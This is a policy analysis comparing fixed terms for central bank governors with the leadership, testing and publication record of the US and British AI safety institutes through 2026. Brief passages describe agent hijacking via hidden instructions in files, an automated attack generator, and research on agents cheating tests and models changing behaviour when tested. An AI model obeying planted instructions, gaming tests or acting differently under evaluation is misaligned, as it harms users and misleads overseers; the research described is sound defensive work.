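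The economists classified 50 of the 132 changes of governor, or 38 per cent, as political. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Part of that difference comes from the method, because an early removal was one of the signs that led the economists to look for a political motive.

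Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no correlation between each country's share of political changes of governor and its score on a recent index of central bank laws. Fixed terms are only one part of such an index, so the result doesn't prove that they are useless, but it is a reason not to expect a high score alone to keep a governor in office.

About 30 per cent of new governors who arrived in a political change belonged to a political party when they took office, compared with about 5 per cent of other new governors. They were also less likely to have risen through the central bank.

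Bolhuis and colleagues estimated the economic effects by comparing countries after they announced a new governor with countries that had no change of governor around the same time. They adjusted for recent trends in inflation, growth, the exchange rate and interest rates, because a government may replace its governor when the economy is already in trouble. They also excluded periods of war, fixed exchange rates or IMF lending.

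After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. Routine changes had no noticeable effect on interest rates. The increase in inflation was statistically significant in the first year, but its size is very uncertain.

The effects were larger when the new governor was "unorthodox", meaning willing to experiment, bend the usual rules or coordinate with the finance ministry. The table gives two of the more precise results. The middle row shows how much professional forecasters expected the central bank to raise its interest rate for each extra percentage point of inflation they expected.

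| | Routine change | Political change, orthodox governor | Political change, unorthodox governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 82 | 32 | 18 |
| Expected rise in the interest rate, in points | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Change in long-term inflation expectations over two years | None | None | Up 0.5 to 1 point |

If expected inflation rose by 4 points, forecasters would expect a governor who arrived in a routine change to raise interest rates by about 2.9 points, and an unorthodox political appointee to raise them by about 2. This fits Barro and Gordon's model of inflation.

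The estimates can't be used to work out how often a fixed term keeps a governor in office, because the data include only governors who left. If a finance minister wanted a governor out in 2010 but gave up after learning that the courts would stop him, the attempt isn't in the data. The data also leave out any governor who kept her job by cutting interest rates when the president asked. These two omissions bias the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

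### Turkey from 2019

Turkey's parliament made the central bank legally independent in 2001, after a banking crisis, and the next three governors each served a full five years. When Turkey moved to an executive presidency in 2018, decrees gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint and dismiss the governor.

In July 2019 Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, whose term ran until 2020, and complained publicly that the governor had not cut interest rates when told to. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut them steeply. Erdoğan dismissed him in November 2020, after the lira had fallen sharply. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main interest rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent. Erdoğan removed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

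The lira lost as much as 15 per cent of its value when markets reopened. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, still cut the interest rate, which reached 8.5 per cent by early 2023, and annual inflation peaked at about 85 per cent in October 2022. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in 2023, when he appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised interest rates again, to 45 per cent.

Erkan resigned in February 2024 after newspaper reports that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. Bolhuis and colleagues classify her exit as a personal scandal rather than a political removal, partly because her deputy took over. The turnover rate would count her exit the same way as Ağbal's.

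A fixed term gave Turkey's governors almost no protection once the president could end it by decree. A government with enough control over the law can remove a governor's legal protection and then dismiss the governor. The reaction of financial markets made the dismissals extremely costly, which may have contributed to the change of policy in 2023, but that change came too late to save Ağbal's job.

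### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

President Trump also spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates from Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and talking about removing him. Powell still served until his term as chair ended in May 2026.

Trump went further with Lisa Cook, whose term as a governor runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Five days later Trump told her he was dismissing her, the first time a president had tried to remove a Fed governor. She sued, and on 9 September a federal court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

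In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices left that order in place because Trump had not given Cook the evidence against her or a chance to answer it. They wanted cause to meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The justices were trying to distinguish unfitness from a president's wish for a more agreeable replacement. The IMF paper had to use newspapers to draw much the same distinction.

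The majority did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were enough to justify removing her. It required a hearing, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), an exchange of written material might be enough.

Trump therefore tried again on 9 October, setting up a "committee of inquiry" to question Cook at the White House, in private but with a published transcript, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. On 6 November lawyers for both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

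Cook has refused to attend the White House hearing, which is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026). In ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Officials have said they may go ahead without her and hold her absence against her. If Trump then removes her a second time, the courts will probably have to decide the question they avoided in June.

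Her protected term has so far kept her in office for more than 15 months after the president tried to remove her, nearly a third of his own four-year term.

Trump has not gotten the interest rates he wanted either. The Fed raised them in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, the chair he had appointed only months earlier. Cook's legal protection can't be the whole explanation, since she has one of 12 votes on the committee that sets rates. Most of the other members would also have to change their minds, and some of them are presidents of regional Fed banks, whom Trump did not appoint.

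### Why Cook stayed and Slaughter didn't

Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, also had a fixed term, in her case seven years. The law protecting her was more specific than Cook's, because it allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired her in March 2025 without claiming any of these. He told her keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

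A lower court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. The Court then struck down the protection by six votes to three, so the more specific wording did not keep her in office.

The justices who voted for Cook relied on history, treating the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept at a distance from the president. The Fed's exception survived by one vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Service calls the Fed the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can remove high-level executive officers at will.

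Concern about financial markets may also have helped Cook. The court posted both rulings online at the same time. The Washington Examiner's *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* (2026), an opinion column, attributed this to the chief justice's wish to spare investors half an hour of knowing that presidents could fire agency heads but not that the Fed was exempt. That is a guess about his motives, but the majority did say that it did not want to create doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions. Few people would describe the Federal Trade Commission or an AI safety institute that way.

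### Prevention, delay and cost

No case here clearly shows a fixed term preventing a removal for good, though Cook's could still become one. The best evidence that fixed terms prevent removals may be that no president tried to fire a Fed governor for 111 years, but presidents had other ways to get what they wanted. President Nixon, for example, could press Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed in the 1970s, for easier money without firing him, and Bolhuis and colleagues cite research on that pressure.

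An attempted removal can also influence people who keep their jobs. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* worried that if any past misstep could cost a governor her seat, she would think about that when deciding how to vote. The same goes for the other governors, who have seen what happened to Cook.

It is easier to show that a fixed term delays removal, but the delay depends on a court keeping the official in office while she sues. Cook remained a governor during her case, but the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter, a commissioner, and two other officials out while they fought their removals. One of the other two was on the National Labor Relations Board, and the other was on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. A victory two years later would help an institute director much less, because her replacement would have overseen the testing of every model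 released in the meantime.

A fixed term makes a removal more visible, because outsiders can compare the departure with the date the term was due to end. When Ağbal left after less than five months, it was clearly not a normal retirement. If an institute's director has no term, her departure after a year could be a dismissal, a planned handover or a move to a better job, and officials can describe it as they please.

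A dismissal may be visible without hurting the government. In the earlier example based on Rogoff's banker, the government would gain 2 by sacking her. Suppose it would also lose 1 from a court fight and 1.5 from a fall in the bond market. The total loss of 2.5 is more than the gain, so the government keeps her. If the bond market didn't react, the loss would be only 1 and the government would sack her. Turkey's experience suggests that some governments will accept even very large market losses.

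### An institute without a bond market

When Erdoğan removed Ağbal, people holding lira had lost money by Monday morning and could see why. If a minister removed the director of an AI safety institute, no price would move in the same way. AI companies' share prices might rise if investors expected gentler testing.

Developers are the closest equivalent to a bond market, since they could stop sharing unreleased models if they no longer trusted the institute. But this would hurt the institute much more than the minister who removed its director. If she did so to get fewer awkward findings, the institute's loss of access to the models would help her.

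American courts may also give an institute's director less protection than they give the Fed's governors. The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges assessing other protected offices may look for examples from the country's founding, as they did for the Fed. The country had a national bank in 1791, but nothing much like an AI testing institute. An institute might avoid the problem as long as it has no regulatory powers, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* also exposes protections for lower-ranking officers and civil servants to challenge. In Britain, Parliament could protect a director by ordinary statute, but a later government with a majority could repeal it, much as Turkey's government changed the rules in 2018.

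The remaining option is to make removals visible, which is easy. A law could require the minister to give the legislature written reasons before removing a director. The United States already has such a rule for inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside government departments. Congress must receive the reasons 30 days in advance. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice. The dismissals attracted plenty of attention, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the officials.

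Removing a director would hurt a government more if it interrupted something that people were waiting for. Investors watch the next interest rate decision because it affects them on a known date. If an institute had to publish a signed report before each major model's release, a director's sudden departure would delay a report that companies, journalists and legislators expected that month. The minister could still appoint someone more obliging, but people would read the new director's first report much more closely.

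## What survived at the US institute, 2025 to 2026

The US institute has lost three directors since February 2025, none of whom had a fixed term. For most of that time it has had no permanent director. Its record gives some idea of how much of an institute's work the staff can continue without a leader whose position is secure.

### Directors and vacancies

Elizabeth Kelly left in early February 2025, a year after her appointment and about two weeks after President Trump returned to office. Insurance Journal reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn, where she called the institute's future "bright". The new administration had not yet made clear what it planned to do with the institute.

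It is unclear who ran the institute for the next 14 months. In June 2025 NIST (2025) gave its advisory committee a list of leadership changes, including new acting heads for finance, facilities, safety and a research laboratory. The same slides described the institute's conversion into CAISI but named no director. The slides that NIST (2026) prepared for the committee the following March listed CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, as the person introducing CAISI, and again named no director. Kane or the head of NIST may have run CAISI from day to day.

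NIST's own leadership was also temporary. Axios (2025) reported in February that Trump had not nominated a director and that the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, could serve until roughly August. NIST had no Senate-confirmed director until Arvind Raman, an engineering dean from Purdue University, took office on 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions.

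Whether Burns had started work matters to the case for fixed terms, because a rule against dismissal without cause might have kept him in the job if he had. If he hadn't, the administration was withdrawing an offer, and the rule would not have protected him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. In its statement, as Mitchell quoted it, the Commerce Department called Fall the "next Director" and did not describe the appointment as temporary. When he resigned three months later, in July, an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances of his resignation.

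Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) said that Fall had resigned, but also cited reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. If Fall had left three months into a six-year term, the department could not have presented his departure as the planned end of a short appointment.

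Raman then became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, according to *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a column from the American standards organisation ANSI. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that CAISI still didn't have one.

| Head of the institute | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | 12 |
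| No director named in NIST's slides | February 2025 to April 2026 | About 14 |
| Collin Burns | April 2026 | 4 days, if he had started |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | 3 |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | July 2026 onwards | 3½ by early November |

The institute had a publicly announced director of its own for about three of the 21 months from Kelly's departure to early November 2026. If Fall's appointment was temporary, the institute had a permanent director for at most four days.

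The turnover rate that economists use for central bank governors would understate this instability. Counting Raman but not Burns, the institute changed its head twice in two years and nine months, or 0.73 times a year, slightly below the rate of 0.83 at Turkey's central bank between 2019 and 2024. But the long vacancy lowers the institute's rate, because a director appointed in the spring of 2025 and replaced a year later would have added another change.

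### The dismissals of early 2025

On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to roughly 500 probationary employees, who were typically in their first year or two in a post. Some had already received verbal notice. The article also said that officials had not settled the final number and that the institute's staff "could" face cuts. The common account that mass layoffs emptied the institute soon after Trump took office goes back to such reports of planned firings.

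Axios put the number of planned layoffs at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and described the institute as "gutted". That fear was reasonable because the institute was only a year old, so most of the people it had hired from outside the government would still have been on probation.

In March Axios reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number expected. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor programmes, so at most 31 could have worked at the institute. None of the 73 was technical staff, so the institute may have lost some administrators or policy staff in this round, but none of its testers.

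The institute could still have lost testers without dismissing them. People who expect to lose their jobs often look for new ones, and the testers had skills that private employers wanted. Some may have resigned or taken a buyout, and neither would appear in a count of dismissals. In November 2026, ABC News mentioned departures from the institute but did not say how many people had left, when or why.

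CAISI's headcount is also uncertain. Transformer reported that the British institute's staff of around 250 was more than three times the size of CAISI's in July 2026. If so, CAISI had about 80 people at most, but this doesn't show whether it had grown or shrunk since Kelly left.

At least one prominent scientist, Paul Christiano, stayed through Kelly's departure, the long vacancy, the confusion over Burns, and Fall's three months. Transformer described Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, a post he had held since the Biden administration. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers and help carry out Trump's July 2025 AI action plan.

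### The organisation and its technical capacity

The institute survived as an organisation. When Lutnick announced its conversion in June 2025, NIST said the institute would stay inside the agency. It continued testing models and working with developers.

The institute's technical capacity is harder to judge, but one line of its research can be followed across the change of government. In January 2025 the institute published its first experiments on agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as answering email. An attacker can hijack it by hiding an instruction in something it reads, such as a message telling it to forward the user's files to a stranger.

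To study this, the staff built an imitation of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then plant hostile instructions and count how often an agent followed them. They also released an improved version of the test code.

By March 2026, according to NIST, the institute's staff had built a system that generates attacks automatically, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because the developer may have trained the model to resist everything on the list, while a real attacker would keep trying new wordings. The system measures how much effort it takes to find a successful attack. On this kind of test, at least, the institute could do more in 2026 than when Trump took office.

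CAISI could also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Seven days later, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The institute needs help from the rest of the government for its most sensitive work. It chairs a task force on the national security risks of AI whose members include the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. These organisations have expertise in weapons, disease and foreign hackers that an AI researcher at NIST would not have. The institute's capacity therefore depends partly on whether they keep taking part, as well as on keeping its own staff.

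The evidence that CAISI lost capacity is that the documents for the leading new models of 2026 credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities, but not CAISI. This may be because CAISI has a smaller budget, or because of confidentiality, since its agreements provide for it to share results with developers privately. On balance, the institute seems to have kept its capacity, but the models it has to test have become much more capable, so the same capacity would not be enough to keep up with them.

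### Testing and the agreements with companies

CAISI continued to test models before release. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing and researching advanced models, as it had since the Biden administration. Its staff had kept this work going for more than a year without a named director, which is some evidence that a stable staff can maintain a commitment when the government changes.

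Nobody told the staff to stop testing. Lutnick's June 2025 instructions included it, so the staff never had to defend it against a hostile secretary. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept cooperating. Testing can therefore survive a long leadership vacancy when the government and the companies both want it to.

The agreements that allow testing also continued, on revised terms. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, developers under such agreements gave CAISI special access to models before and after release, and waived their normal terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards. In return, CAISI shared its results with them in confidence. The access is much the same as in the agreements Kelly made in August 2024.

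In May 2026, CAISI announced its newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The removal doesn't end the agreements, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the department later weakens them, because they have less to compare the new terms with.

### The research agenda

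The aims of the research changed more than the methods did. Kelly's institute had set out to measure and counter the risks of increasingly powerful AI. In March 2026 NIST listed five "focus areas" for CAISI:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
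- protecting American AI from adversaries

Secure deployment was the only item on the list that clearly had room for research into whether an advanced model might escape human control, so a tester who joined to study that would have to do it under that heading. Other parts of the March presentation describe tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, so CAISI had not dropped its older concerns. But it was also planning evaluation projects to help hospitals, banks and schools adopt AI, which would compete with safety research for a small staff's time.

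Staff adapted the hijacking research to new aims. They first studied whether attackers could take over AI agents in general. By 2026 they were also using the automated system to compare American and Chinese models, and they reported that the Chinese ones were much more vulnerable. The finding is useful, and it suits an administration that wants other countries to buy American technology. It also gave staff a reason to keep improving a test that would work equally well on American models.

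Some of the research had no obvious political purpose. CAISI staff published work on how AI agents cheat in tests to get higher scores, and drafted guidance on running automated evaluations. They also asked the public for advice on securing AI agents and received about 400 submissions. This sort of work probably continued because both administrations found it useful and neither found it embarrassing.

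### The halt in publication

CAISI kept publishing test results for more than a year after Trump returned to office. It reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including how far they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. Trump's AI action plan had asked for research on this question, and for CAISI to publish the results "as appropriate".

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order gave people outside the Commerce Department work very close to CAISI's, and some officials complained that CAISI was already doing it.

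A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally.

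CAISI had good reason to withhold particular results and methods. If it reported that one model was far better than its rivals at breaking into computer networks, criminals would know which model to try. A detailed account of how testers got past that model's safeguards would be worse. But CAISI could have published a list of the models it had tested, with dates, without helping anyone carry out an attack.

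Objections came from both parties. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted the need to involve the NSA, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

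The halt was only partial, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, more than six weeks after the order. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The institutes did not name the American models, so readers could not tell which was the most dangerous. The institutes may have wanted to respect the companies' confidentiality or to avoid advertising the best hacking tools.

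In his August letter, Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the administration's plan had asked for this research. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why CAISI could not publish its reports, why the details of the agreements had disappeared and why the directors had gone. In November, ABC News was still reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The Kimi K3 assessment and the draft guidance that NIST was still issuing were exceptions, but the regular reports on models had not resumed.

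The institute kept publishing these reports through a change of president, a change of name and the 14 months without a named director. It stopped in the middle of a presidential term, after officials had become worried about what the models could do. An assessment in January 2026, a year after Trump took office, would have counted publication as a commitment that had lasted. A director's term that extends past the next election would not protect against this kind of reversal unless the director also had the authority to publish.

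### Reporting to the White House

White House officials were helping to run CAISI before the public knew about it. In October 2026 the news website The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Fall replaced Burns around the time of that invitation. If The Information is right, Fall shared control of CAISI with two senior White House officials for most or all of his three months in the job, and one of them helped to stop CAISI's reports.

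The Information also reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, which had just been renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report didn't name the officials. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

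In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told ABC News that people at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be a milder form of the October plan or a separate step. Neither account establishes that the three officials had moved.

The official's complaint about coordination has some basis, since CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little in the dispute over Mythos and Fable. CAISI also played only a small part in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If its senior scientists had worked in the White House, they might at least have been present when officials misunderstood a test result.

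But critics fear political interference in the findings, and an informal arrangement makes that harder to detect. If a statute required the institute to send its reports to the White House for review, Congress could request the original report and compare it with the reviewed version. If a White House official instead phoned a tester to suggest a gentler summary, an original version might not exist. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told ABC News that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts carry out policy for the public.

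The move could also weaken the institute's technical work. Three senior people would be a large loss for an organisation of 80 or fewer, particularly with the director of NIST running it part-time. Even if they advised the White House well, the institute might have nobody with the authority to settle disagreements about how to run a test.

### Experts who stay while the direction changes

The table applies the test of whether commitments survived to the four parts of the institute's work.

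| Commitment | Position in November 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Continued | Lutnick kept it as a task, staff carried it out and companies supplied the models |
| Agreements with companies | Continued on revised terms, with fewer public details | Lutnick's department and the companies |
| Published evaluations of models | Almost stopped from June 2026 | White House officials, including Cairncross |
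| Research agenda | Similar methods, different aims | Lutnick and the White House set the aims, and staff adapted their work |

The staff had most influence over how to do the work. They could improve a hijacking test, decide what counted as cheating and maintain a relationship with a developer while there was no director, but they could not decide whether to release the results outside the government. Much the same happened at the invented Model Testing Office.

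Staff continuity still made a difference. If NIST had dismissed the testers in February 2025, CAISI would have had much less to publish in the following year, and a future government that wanted to restart the reports would first have to rebuild the team. Restarting them is easier with the staff in place, because a government could quickly reverse the order to stop publishing.

A director with a secure term might have resisted the halt, but only if that director also had legal authority over publication and disagreed with the White House about Mythos and similar models. Fall's position did not meet these conditions, and there is no public sign that he objected. Given his background in government science, he might sincerely have agreed that the results were too dangerous to publish.

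The staff may also become less willing to stay, as Gailmard and Patty's model would predict. A tester whose warnings go to officials who may ignore them, and whose methods no longer appear under her name, has less influence and builds less of a reputation. She might finish her current project before leaving, in which case any loss of capacity would come well after the halt. The departures that ABC News reported could be the start of this loss, or ordinary turnover in a field where AI companies pay several times as much.

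## What survived at the British institute through changes of government

The British institute has worked under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. None of them tried to close it, and the most serious interruption to its work came from Washington. It has kept most of its commitments, although its directors have had no more legal protection than their American counterparts.

### From a taskforce to the prime minister's office

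In 2023, Henry de Zoete, then Sunak's AI adviser, led the work to set up the institute out of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office, became its founding director.

The institute has been through only one change of governing party, when Labour won the July 2024 election and the institute was eight months old. De Zoete left his post that month, but Ilott stayed.

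Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, and its focus shifted towards security. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, objected to the new direction. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

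Burnham's government abolished the institute's parent department in July 2026, moving the institute into the prime minister's office and the main research funding body into a new business department. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. On 30 November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

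Some evidence suggests the disruption Tarassenko feared did occur. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute and had no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete, who had only just become director. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but so may the change of director or ordinary slowness. The technical staff seem to have been less affected, since they still produced their quick joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI that July.

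### Three directors in three years

| Person | Post at the institute | Period | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Late 2023 to about September 2025 | Director general for AI, then head of the AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | About September 2025 to August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | August 2026 onwards | — |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, after several earlier posts | August 2026 onwards | — |
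| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Until the end of September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute |

Beaumont's starting date is approximate because the institute did not announce it. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had joined the month before, and that the institute confirmed his role only after the publication asked. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, covered the news on 24 October. The public therefore did not learn of the change for several weeks. If the post had carried a fixed term, people would at least have known that Ilott was leaving early.

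UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointments of de Zoete and Burnikell in August. De Zoete started about a month after Burnham became prime minister, but the new government probably did not remove its predecessor's choice to make room for him, because the post had only an interim holder and the Starmer government had advertised it in June. If de Zoete stays for the three years the advertisement asked for, he will leave in August 2029, just as the next general election is due.

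The British institute changed directors twice in three years, a turnover rate of 0.67 a year, compared with 0.73 at the US institute. The rates are similar even though one institute spent 14 months with no named director and the other replaced its directors within weeks. The measure also counts Ilott's departure as a complete loss, which it wasn't.

### People who changed jobs but stayed close

Ilott became interim director general for AI in August 2025, and his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities. In June 2026 he briefed candidates for his old job. Two months later, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would run the AI Taskforce, which is in the same office as the institute.

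De Zoete left government when the Conservatives lost power but returned under Labour, even though he had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and worked for the campaign to leave the European Union. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported that he took a part-time civil service post in March 2026 as an adviser on AI and investment. Five months later he was running the institute he had helped to create.

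Leung became Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025 and began dividing her time between the institute and the prime minister's office (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said she would continue to give strategic advice as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

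Burnikell has stayed on under all three prime ministers. He was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

Rules on tenure don't capture this kind of continuity. If de Zoete wants to know why the institute accepted a particular condition from a developer in 2024, Burnikell may remember. If he doesn't, de Zoete could ask Ilott, who works in the same part of government. Former leaders near the prime minister can also object if somebody proposes to cut the institute's staff.

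This arrangement is fragile, though, because it depends on a few people whom successive prime ministers have trusted. A prime minister who distrusted them could stop listening to all of them at once without breaking any rule. Friends in the prime minister's office are least useful to a director whom the government dislikes, which is when a protected term would help most. People's interests also change with their jobs. Ilott's taskforce has to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, so his priorities may not always match the institute's.

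### Whether two leaders are safer than one

In its June 2026 advertisement, the AI Security Institute made the director and the chief research officer jointly responsible for strategy, delivery and reputation. If the director leaves, the chief research officer has equal authority and can approve tests and settle disputes about results until a successor arrives. The US institute had nobody with a similar public mandate during its long vacancy.

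Having two leaders makes a complete loss of leadership less likely and a partial loss more likely. If each leader has a one-in-four chance of leaving in a given year, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for losing a single director. But the chance of losing at least one of them is about 44 per cent. Their decisions may also be related, because a quarrel with a minister over publication could drive out both.

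The director and the chief research officer also have different knowledge and contacts. If the director left, the chief research officer could keep the tests running but might not have the director's contacts in the intelligence agencies. Without the chief research officer, the director might not be able to tell whether a weaker test was good enough.

Leung stepped back in autumn 2026, about six weeks after the news of de Zoete's appointment, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has also left. Burnikell's experience of running the research teams probably made those losses easier to absorb. His title is chief strategy officer, but in November he and de Zoete wrote to the prime minister together as the institute's "Directors", so the formal division of duties may have changed since June.

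### Staff and technical capacity

The June advertisement put the institute's staff at about 200, over 100 of them technical. Another 2026 advertisement put the total at about 250. The difference could reflect growth, vacancies or rounding.

Neither advertisement gives a retention rate, which would be more useful here than a staff total. An institute with 100 technical staff could have employed 90 of them the year before, or only 50. The 24-month contracts and the institute's concern about retention are reasons to suspect considerable turnover, but they aren't enough to estimate the rate.

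The institute's work is better evidence of its capacity. In May 2026 The Star described a test that required models to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute found that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Its researchers were also studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Both kinds of work need experienced people and access to the best models.

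Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, has users in several other national institutes and among independent testers in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If the institute lost its own testers, others would still use some of their methods.

By this evidence the institute still has its technical capacity, and has probably increased it since 2024.

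### The interruption to testing before release

The institute tested leading models before release under Sunak and Starmer. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), citing Politico in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the purpose was to secure US systems first and explained, "Because they're American companies".

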